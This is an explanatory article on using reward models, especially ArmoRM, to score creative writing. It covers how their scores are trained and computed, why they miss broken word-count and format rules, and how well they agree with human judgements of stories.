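# Reward models such as ArmoRM as measures of creative quality, and why they miss broken length and format rules

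## Reward models, creative tasks and hard constraints

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. It learns from ratings that people or other AI models have given to earlier responses. Developers of large language models first wanted these scores for training, where having people rate every output would be impractical. Researchers now also use them to measure the quality of text, including stories, poems and lists of story ideas. When used this way, the score is a quality proxy, meaning a substitute for human judgement of the text.

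Creative prompts often include rules, which make it harder to use a reward model as a proxy for quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that begins "List 5 words that could be used in a story titled", gives a title such as "The Eyes of the World", and forbids anything in the answer except the five words. Suppose one model answers *eyes, world, people, see, look*, and another answers *lighthouse, cataract, satellite, keyhole, mirage, spyglass, ember, tide, vigil*. The first list is dull and the second is much better material for a story, but the second has nine words instead of five. Scoring the two lists requires deciding how much the broken rule should count against the better words.

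ArmoRM, the open reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used to measure quality, did not penalise answers with the wrong number of words, so they set the score of every such answer to zero by hand. If a prompt explicitly asks for five words and the answer gives nine, a novelist stuck on the first page would probably still find them useful, but a programmer whose software has five slots to fill would discard them.

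### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then need examples of good and bad responses. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, developers most often get these by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each resulting example consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

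The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into something a computer can train on. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B depends on the difference between the two strengths:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the person really made:

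loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected response a score of 1. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training reduces the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Once the difference for this pair reaches 3, the loss is only 0.05, and further training on the pair changes the model very little.

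The loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model depends only on the difference between two scores, as Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, so a score has no natural zero or pass mark. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often just better than the one beside it, and that both may be wrong. If a prompt asks for a list of five words and a labeller compares a list of seven with a list of nine, one of them still enters the data as the chosen response.

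The other common method is regression on absolute ratings. Here a rater gives each response a mark, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the reward model learns to predict the mark. The loss is the squared error: if the rater gave a 4 and the model predicted 3.4, the loss is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. With several marks for each response, the errors add up:

loss = (predicted mark 1 − true mark 1)² + (predicted mark 2 − true mark 2)² + ...

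Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained its 19 rating predictions directly on ratings because converting ratings into pairs loses information. Some popular preference datasets began as ratings out of 5, which their users then converted into pairs. After the conversion, a pair rated 1 and 5 carries the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, although the first gap is much larger and the second might only reflect the rater's mood.

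In practice the two methods perform about equally well. *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues' test, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing would earn 50%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 93.0 on it for the best regression model and 92.7 for the best Bradley-Terry model. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the trained regression model reached 93.7, so the two kinds of data seem to hold somewhat different information.

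A newer design, the generative reward model, writes a critique of the response before scoring it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and most of the literature in between still treat a single score as what training needs, whatever produces it.

### Why creative writing needs a learned score

A program can check the answer to a sum or a factual question against a key, but there is no such key for a poem. Lambert illustrates this with two poems about an optimistic goldfish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote in February 2025. One rhymes neatly and ends on love and grace, while the other is looser and jokes about a three-second memory. A reader may well prefer one, but could not show that someone who prefers the other is wrong.

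Human readers are the obvious judges, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the labellers disagreed with one another. Those sets cover chat and summaries, and there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about poems. A reward model gives the same story the same score each time, and it can score thousands of stories in an afternoon. Lanchantin and colleagues used a trained reward model for their word-list task because the task had no reward that a program could verify.

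Researchers use reward model scores in several ways. The simplest is to compare systems, either by averaging the scores of each system's responses or by calculating a win rate, which is how often one system outscores another on the same prompt.

Scores can also be used to select responses, without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to the same prompt and the user gets only the one with the highest score. For example, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) generated 32 responses per instruction in *Agentic Reward Modeling*.

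*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model. Human labellers can supply the pairs, but a common shortcut is to score a pool of responses with a reward model and pair the best with the worst.

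*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the first response gets about +1.4 and becomes more probable, the last gets about −1.4 and becomes less probable, and the middle two get 0.

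A wrong score makes the results of a comparison inaccurate, but it does more harm in training, where it changes the model and recurs many thousands of times. If a vivid nine-word answer scores above its group's average, GRPO makes nine-word answers more common.

### Hard and soft constraints

The demand for five words is a hard constraint, meaning a requirement whose fulfilment anyone can check objectively. A soft constraint takes judgement. Peng and colleagues draw the line between surface form, such as length and format, and meaning, such as style. Creative prompts mix the two freely:

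| Requirement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five words | Hard | Count the words |
| Fourteen lines | Hard | Count the lines |
| Use the words "lantern" and "tide" | Hard | Search the text |
| A character as a JSON object with name, city and occupation | Hard | Parse the text and look for the three fields |
| Start each sentence with the letter g | Hard | Split the text into sentences and compare first letters |
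| A funny tone | Soft | Ask a reader or a language model |
| The manner of a Victorian ghost story | Soft | Ask a reader or a language model |

A verifier checks whether a response meets a constraint. It can be a few lines of code for a hard constraint, but for a soft one it is usually an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. JSON is a standard text format for data with named fields. Lanchantin and colleagues used a JSON character task like the one in the table alongside their word lists, and a simple program gave a reward of 1 to a valid object with all the fields and 0 to anything else.

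A hard constraint does not necessarily make the writing worse. The rule about the letter g comes from Lambert, who judged the goldfish poem that obeyed it better than the one the same model wrote without it.

The standard test of hard constraints is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts has one or more instructions of 25 types that a program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times, writing 450 to 500 words, or avoiding commas. The researchers left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear. In late 2023, GPT-4 complied with 84% of the individual instructions, but with every instruction in only 77% of the prompts.

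*AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of that name, gives an example of the checker's input. One prompt asks for tips on managing stress, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker receives the names of the two rules with their numbers, 3 and 100, and returns true or false for each. The developers gave the response a reward of 1 if both were true and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the advice.

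Even this kind of check can misjudge a response. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set phrase. If the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks break an exact text match, though no human would call the instruction broken. They therefore also report a loose accuracy, which accepts a response if it passes after the program strips out the formatting or drops the first or last line. The looser check can make mistakes too, since a response that is too long may pass once its first line is gone. These are edge cases, though, and checking a count doesn't require literary judgment.

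IFEval soon became too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and argued that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. On 58 new types, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Newer models also fall short. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested 17 models on drafting documents, with some constraints checked by program and others judged. On constraints that applied to the whole document, no model averaged above 0.85. Models still break rules often enough that it matters how a score treats those failures.

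### Quality comes in degrees, compliance does not

Creative work under rules is hard to score mostly because a single number has to combine quality, which varies by degree, with rules that are either met or broken, such as a requirement that a list have five words.

Program checks alone do not solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues object that IFEval and similar tests do not measure performance on the main task, so a model can score well on the constraints while neglecting what the user asked for. This also happens in training. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for passing program checks, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They call the harm slight, but that seems an understatement for a loss of more than a third. Their example of the conflict is a tiramisu recipe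 in which no word may appear twice. A model that puts the rule first will follow it at the expense of the recipe.

Adding the two signals together requires choosing their relative weights. Suppose a reward model gives the five dull words 0.4 and the nine vivid words 0.9, and a researcher adds a bonus for obeying the word count. With a bonus of 0.3, the nine-word list still scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.7. With a bonus of 0.6, the five-word list scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. The order flips at 0.5, and neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor rating regression determines whether the bonus should be above or below that point, so the researcher has to decide how much writing quality to give up for obeying the rule.

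Setting the score to zero, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, avoids having to decide how much to penalize each violation. This is easy to defend when the prompt asks for five words, because the count is most of the task. It would be harder to defend for a 500-word story, where a response of 503 words would score no better than one of 5,000. The method also works only if zero is a low score. The average ArmoRM scores in their experiments were around 0.15, so a zero did count as a penalty. But adding the same constant to all of a pure Bradley-Terry model's scores doesn't change its loss, so such a model might give good responses negative scores, and a zero would then reward breaking the rule.

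## How ArmoRM computes its score

A language model first turns the prompt and the response into a list of numbers. A linear layer turns those numbers into 19 predicted ratings, which run roughly from 0 to 1, and a small gating network sets the weight of each rating based only on the prompt. ArmoRM's score is the weighted average of these ratings, after a correction for wordiness. Its scores therefore have a more definite scale than those of a pure Bradley-Terry model.

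Wang and colleagues chose this design so that people could inspect the reward model. Their main example was length bias, the tendency of reward models to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. A developer who could see that a high score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length could remove the length part. For creative work, a similar breakdown could show whether a story scored well for its prose or for following the prompt. But these uses depend on the 19 ratings measuring what their names suggest, and there are good reasons to doubt that some of them do.

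### From text to 19 ratings

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model that several of them had helped train from Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct. They removed the layer that produced its single score and froze the rest, known as the backbone, so training ArmoRM did not change how the backbone processes text.

The backbone's 32 layers process the prompt and response as one text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers, called the token's hidden state. ArmoRM predicts its ratings from the last token's hidden state alone. Each hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole response. This hidden state is the same size whether the response is a five-word list or a two-thousand-word story.

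Each of the 19 objective heads multiplies these numbers by weights of its own and adds up the results:

rating = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + ... + w₄₀₉₆ × h₄₀₉₆

Together, the 19 heads have fewer than 80,000 of the model's about 7.5 billion weights. Since the backbone never changed, Wang and colleagues could compute the hidden states once, save them, and fit the heads with linear regression on a CPU.

This takes little compute, but it ties ArmoRM closely to its predecessor, because a head can only use information already in the earlier reward model's final hidden state. If that state does not contain the length of a list in a usable form, no head can penalise a wrong word count.

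The choice of Llama as ArmoRM's base model may also affect its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same kind of difference in the underlying language models. So when ArmoRM scores a list of single words for a story, part of the score may reflect Llama's original training more than anybody's ratings.

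### Where the ratings come from

Wang and colleagues took the ratings from eight existing datasets. Seven of them supply the 19 objectives:

| Source dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Is safe |
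| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, code style, code explanation, code instruction following, code readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge LM |

The eighth, a set of 2,400 mathematics examples, adds data to UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective.

Ratings run from 0 to 4 in the HelpSteer dataset and from 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings linearly to between 0 and 1. BeaverTails has only safe and unsafe labels, which they converted to 1 and 0.

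ArmoRM has separate heads for similar objectives from different datasets, because the raters and their instructions differed. For example, it has two helpfulness heads. One predicts the ratings that 200 annotators in the United States gave for HelpSteer, and the other predicts the ratings that GPT-4 gave for UltraFeedback.

Merging the datasets left many ratings missing. An example from HelpSteer, for instance, has ratings for only five of the 19 objectives. Wang and colleagues left the missing ratings out of the loss. With a frozen backbone and a linear layer, this amounts to 19 separate regressions, each fitted only to the examples that have the relevant rating. The code-complexity head was fitted only to 50,000 answers to programming tasks. It still produces a number for a sonnet, but that number is hard to interpret because no sonnets were rated for code complexity.

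Two of ArmoRM's heads are named for instruction following, and one of those is for code. The most relevant head for a prompt that demands exactly five words is therefore UltraFeedback's, which predicts the mark GPT-4 would have given for following instructions but does not count words. No head is named for creativity or originality, and the only style head is for code.

### The verbosity correction

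Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity: responses with a high verbosity rating also tended to get high ratings for other things. Any weighted average of such ratings would favour wordy responses. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbose

Here r_i is the rating from head i, r_verbose is the rating from HelpSteer's verbosity head, and λ_i sets the size of the penalty for that objective. Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, the right value would have a simple formula:

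λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts rating i from verbosity. If helpfulness tends to rise by 0.5 for every rise of 1 in verbosity, λ is 0.5 and the correction cancels the trend. Wang and colleagues instead used the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the responses rather than the sizes of their ratings. The formula therefore no longer gives the exact λ, but the idea is the same.

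The correction also discounts some real quality. If longer answers in UltraFeedback were often more helpful because they contained more, their ratings still lose the part that verbosity could have predicted. The penalty depends on a predicted verbosity rating rather than a word count, so a response that exceeds a word limit gets no particular penalty for it.

A correlation of zero on UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee zero elsewhere. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose et al., 2025) used ArmoRM to filter short stories and found that its scores correlated negatively with length, so the correction may have gone too far for those stories.

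### The gating network

The heads produce 19 numbers, but ranking responses requires a single one. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights would be too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and hardly at all when it is a request for help with mathematics. The gating network therefore sets new weights for each prompt.

It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's hidden state for the last token of the prompt, which the backbone has to compute anyway on its way to the response. A final step, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. The score is then the weighted sum of the corrected ratings:

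score = g₁ × r₁′ + g₂ × r₂′ + ... + g₁₉ × r₁₉′

The gate's input does not include the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. The weight on instruction following therefore does not increase when a response breaks a rule.

Wang and colleagues trained the gate last, keeping the backbone and the heads fixed. They used about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, none of them dedicated to creative writing. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an additional scaling factor, β:

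P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score_chosen − score_rejected))

The factor β multiplies the gap between two responses' scores, because weighted averages of numbers between 0 and 1 don't differ by much. Without it, a gap of 0.1 would give the higher-scoring response only a 0.52 probability of being preferred, and the loss could never get very low. Wang and colleagues started β at 100 and let training adjust it.

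This loss does not use the names of the heads. Training raises a weight whenever that helps rank the chosen response higher. If the code-complexity rating happens to help with vocabulary questions, it will get a large weight for those questions.

### An example with three heads

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified ArmoRM with only three heads to score the two word lists from the previous section, the five dull words and the nine vivid ones. The gate gives a weight of 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.4 to instruction following, and almost none to verbosity, so verbosity affects the score only through the correction.

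| Head | Weight | λ | Five dull words | Nine vivid words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0 | not needed | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For the five dull words, the corrected helpfulness rating is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, and the corrected instruction-following rating is 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.72. The score is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.588.

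For the nine vivid words, the corrected ratings are 0.65 and 0.58, and the score is 0.622. The longer list scores higher, even though its instruction-following rating is lower and its verbosity correction is larger. With β at 100, the 0.034 gap in scores corresponds to a probability of 0.97 that a person would choose the nine words.

The result depends heavily on the gate. If the two weights were swapped, the five-word response would score 0.632 and the nine-word response 0.608. A modest preference in the ratings for following instructions can therefore decide which response scores higher or disappear from the result, depending on weights that the gate sets independently of the responses.

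### The disputed creativity meters

In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande and colleagues describe the gate quite differently. They say ArmoRM has 19 "meter" heads for crowd-rated qualities, and they mention creativity first. They write that on creative-writing prompts, more than 70% of the weight falls on creativity-related meters and less than 2% on code style. If this were right, ArmoRM would be a much better measure of creative quality than its training data suggest.

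The description does not fit the published list of objectives. There is no creativity head, and UltraFeedback, the dataset with the most examples, got its ratings from GPT-4, not from a crowd. The 70% figure might hold if it counts broad heads such as overall quality, helpfulness and coherence as related to creativity. But those heads are just as relevant to a question about income tax, so a large weight on them would be little evidence of how ArmoRM treats creative writing. Deshpande and colleagues give no measurement to support the figure.

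There is one real example of the gate's behaviour, and it is an odd one. On the page that accompanies the public release of the model, Wang and colleagues go through a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They print the three largest coefficients after the verbosity correction, ignoring the sign:

| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
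| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The gate cannot produce a negative weight. Verbosity has a negative coefficient because the correction subtracts some of the verbosity score from every other head's score. The other 16 heads each have a coefficient of 0.079 or less, so most of the weight is divided into small amounts across many heads. The largest share goes to a head trained on programming answers.

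One prompt can't show how the gate weights the heads for stories, and a request for synonyms is a vocabulary question, although it is fairly close to a request for five story words. The example does show that the weights need not follow the names of the heads. Anyone could test the 70% figure by running the released model on a few hundred story prompts and averaging the weights, which would take little compute because the gate needs only prompts. Until somebody publishes such a test, there is no good reason to rely on the figure.

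### RewardBench results, then and since

The case for ArmoRM as a general judge of quality was based on its RewardBench results. In the blog post announcing the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported that it scored 89.0 and ranked first on the leaderboard. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, scored 84.3.

Most of the improvement came from the gate. Wang and colleagues tested a version with the same heads and verbosity correction but fixed weights, and it scored 84.9. The heads and the correction therefore added 1.3 points to the starting model's score, and the gate added another 4.1. The gate helped most in the two hardest categories. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose from 62.3 to 76.8, and on reasoning from 92.5 to 97.3, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. This is fairly strong evidence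 that weights should depend on the prompt, but only indirect evidence about stories and poems, because RewardBench has no creative writing category.

ArmoRM soon lost its lead. In the paper that followed the blog post, a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model already scored slightly higher, at 89.3, and other reward models had passed 93 before the end of 2024.

The leaderboard has also become less informative. AIMS's *RewardBench* page, part of a Stanford catalogue of tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward, a later leader, removed 4,957 training pairs for overlapping with RewardBench prompts. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor, a reward model must find the one correct response among four. ArmoRM is not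 among the 21 top models it lists, the lowest of which averaged 72.5.

ArmoRM is still useful. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* includes it among the five reward models it examines, and because ArmoRM is open and many researchers have used it, results are easier to compare across studies. But first place on a leaderboard in May 2024 is a poor reason to trust its scores in 2026, especially on a kind of text that the leaderboard never covered.

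### How small the score differences are

ArmoRM's scores are very close together. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a paper about a software library for examining the insides of reward models, compared ArmoRM with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on about 695 RewardBench pairs. ArmoRM's average score gap between the better and the worse response ranged from 0.02 on pairs about correctness to 0.10 on pairs about safety. Skywork's average gaps ranged from 4.5 to 9.4.

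Nadaf's library takes a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads and leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so the ArmoRM figures are not quite gaps in the model's final score. But the final scores are just as close together. Deshpande and colleagues scored short stories from three language models before and after several kinds of training, and every average fell between 0.137 and 0.159, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

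A difference of 0.01 on this scale matters, because the loss multiplies each gap by β. At β's starting value of 100, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that people would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.05 to more than 0.99. Training then adjusted β, so these figures are only a guide, but ArmoRM's gaps are small mostly because of the units it uses. In the synonyms example, a fall of 0.5 in the instruction-following rating would have lowered the score by 0.04, a large change for ArmoRM. A missed word count can therefore lower the score substantially, provided that the rating drops in response.

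Setting a score to zero, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, is also drastic on this scale. A drop from 0.15 to 0 is roughly ten times the standard deviation among Deshpande and colleagues' stories. Differences in writing quality would rarely produce so large a gap, so under this rule even the dullest list of five words will almost certainly score higher than the best list of nine.

### Whether the heads measure what their names suggest

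Some researchers use individual heads as separate measures. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses HelpSteer's helpfulness head to measure helpfulness and UltraFeedback's honesty head to measure honesty, with coherence, complexity and verbosity as further checks. One could try the same with stories, for example by using the coherence head to check whether a plot makes sense.

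Wang and colleagues offer a small check of their own. For the synonyms prompt, they score a real response from HelpSteer's validation data, a list of nine words that includes "Stunning" twice and opens with two adverbs. The human ratings and ArmoRM's predictions, both on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, were as follows:

| Objective | Human rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
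| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The predictions are all somewhat low, but their order nearly matches that of the five actual ratings. This is encouraging, but it is only one response, and it comes from a dataset that also supplied the training ratings.

Nadaf's study examines ArmoRM's internal workings but gives limited detail about individual heads. It found that ArmoRM relies on different internal components for different kinds of pairs. Among the ten components that contributed most to the score, the overlap between one kind of pair and another averaged 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 0.88 for Skywork. ArmoRM's preferences also formed at less predictable depths in the network, which Nadaf attributes to its design with several objectives and a gate. The gate is a doubtful explanation because the library leaves it out of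 its calculations, so the averaged heads or the backbone must be responsible.

Nadaf also tested for biases by scoring pairs of answers with the same content but different presentation. ArmoRM seemed to give higher scores for a confident tone and heavy formatting, both of which Skywork penalised, while length had almost no effect on its scores. Each test used only two or three pairs, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 before drawing conclusions. The tests are worth repeating on a larger scale because favouring headings and bullet points would be a serious flaw in a model used to score fiction.

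An informal audit posted online measured how often each of ArmoRM's 19 heads gave the higher rating to the response that people had preferred. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices collected by Anthropic, only one head reached 65%, and the helpfulness head scored 43%, which is worse than guessing. On RewardBench, 17 heads reached 65%. The poor hh-rlhf result is weaker evidence against the heads than it appears, because people chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. The less harmful response may be a refusal, which a good helpfulness head should often rate low.

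More seriously, the audit gives results for heads named engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, which ArmoRM does not have, so many of its results cannot be matched to a real objective. Its results for the five HelpSteer heads are the safest to use, because it tested them on HelpSteer2, a later Nvidia dataset with the same five ratings. For each head, the audit selected pairs of responses in which that head's rating differed by at least two points and the others by no more than one. The verbosity head ranked 95% of its pairs correctly and the complexity head 86%, though the complexity head had only 35 pairs. The helpfulness, coherence and correctness heads ranked only about two-thirds of their pairs correctly.

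The heads seem to do best at rating how long or elaborate an answer is, and noticeably worse at rating how good it is. The helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 across the hh-rlhf responses, which suggests that those two heads measure nearly the same thing. A researcher who used the coherence head to judge plots would rely on a measure that picked the more coherent of two chat answers about 67% of the time, even on data much like its training set.

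## How well reward scores agree with people about creative writing

Even when a response obeys every rule in the prompt, its reward score may be a poor measure of how good the writing is. Researchers usually check this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have already picked the better one. As on RewardBench, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred text gets the higher score, and random guessing would get 50%. A model with 55% accuracy therefore makes only 10% fewer mistakes than random guessing.

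### Pairs matched for correctness and length

In most preference data, the better text also tends to be the more correct one, so a reward model can pick the better of two stories by detecting grammar mistakes in the other, without judging style. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, role-playing, humour, non-fiction, promotional writing and functional documents. Its definition of creative writing is broad, since functional documents include product manuals and meeting minutes.

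Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammar mistakes, factual errors or clear violations of the prompt, so the test does not measure whether reward models notice broken rules. Trained annotators marked the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The test included a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the marks differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

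| Type of model | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Prompted LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues compare the first two averages with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is the English result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%.

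The low average for standard reward models is also less reliable than it looks. One of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out both sets of English results raises the average to 54.7%, which is still poor. Ying and colleagues call the performance of these models statistically indistinguishable from chance, but this is wrong for at least RM-Mistral-7B, which got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right. Random guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100.

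Reported accuracy also varies widely between genres, with AceMath scoring only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the accuracies for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, so it probably had 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right. A sample that small is not enough to draw conclusions about poetry.

The texts were only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. This difference would have raised the score of a reward model that favoured longer texts, so a preference for length cannot explain the low scores, though it may have contributed to the high ones.

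Ying and colleagues did not test ArmoRM. The closest model they tested was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which, like ArmoRM, is built on Llama. It scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. These scores are a reason to doubt ArmoRM, but the two models were trained on different data.

### Reward models trained on writing

If general reward models have learned little about style, an obvious remedy is to train one on writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, did this with 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by expert writers. They assumed that each edited version was better than its draft, and each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. They trained several Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRMs) on 1,000 of these examples. The best one, built on ModernBERT-Large, a language model far smaller than ArmoRM, learned both to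 choose between two paragraphs and to predict their scores.

"AI-Slop to AI-Polish?" combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, most of them by experts. The best writing quality reward model (WQRM) averaged 74.3% accuracy across the five datasets. A Skywork reward model that scored 93% on RewardBench scored 60.5%, and GPT-4o, without examples in its prompt, scored 40.9%, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o did worst when comparing human writing with AI writing, because it usually preferred the AI's. In one of the paper's examples, a language model picks an AI-written restaurant scene over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

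Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked their model with nine professional writers. For each of 100 drafts by language models, an editing model produced 20 revisions. The writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest WQRM score, without using the scores. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers agreed with the WQRM 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, so small differences in the score are nearly meaningless for a single pair.

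*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger and cheaper source of judgements. It collects stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. A first version came out in July 2025, and the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL) published the study in its conference proceedings in March 2026.

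A story may get more votes just because it was posted earlier, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. The vote counts also had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so more pairs were removed to balance longer and shorter winners. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. A small reward model trained without the length balancing scored only 70% on the test and, in most cases, strongly preferred the longer story.

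The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit votes on 73% of the test pairs. Fein and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model and a generative reward model, which both reached 78%. Training the generative model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%, although the work of Ying and colleagues suggests it should have raised it.

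A further experiment tested whether the Bradley-Terry model's rankings also matched people's preferences for AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model had ranked best and worst. They preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is weak support for Fein and colleagues' conclusion that the model agrees with people, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. The test also resembles how researchers would use such a model, since they mostly score AI-written text.

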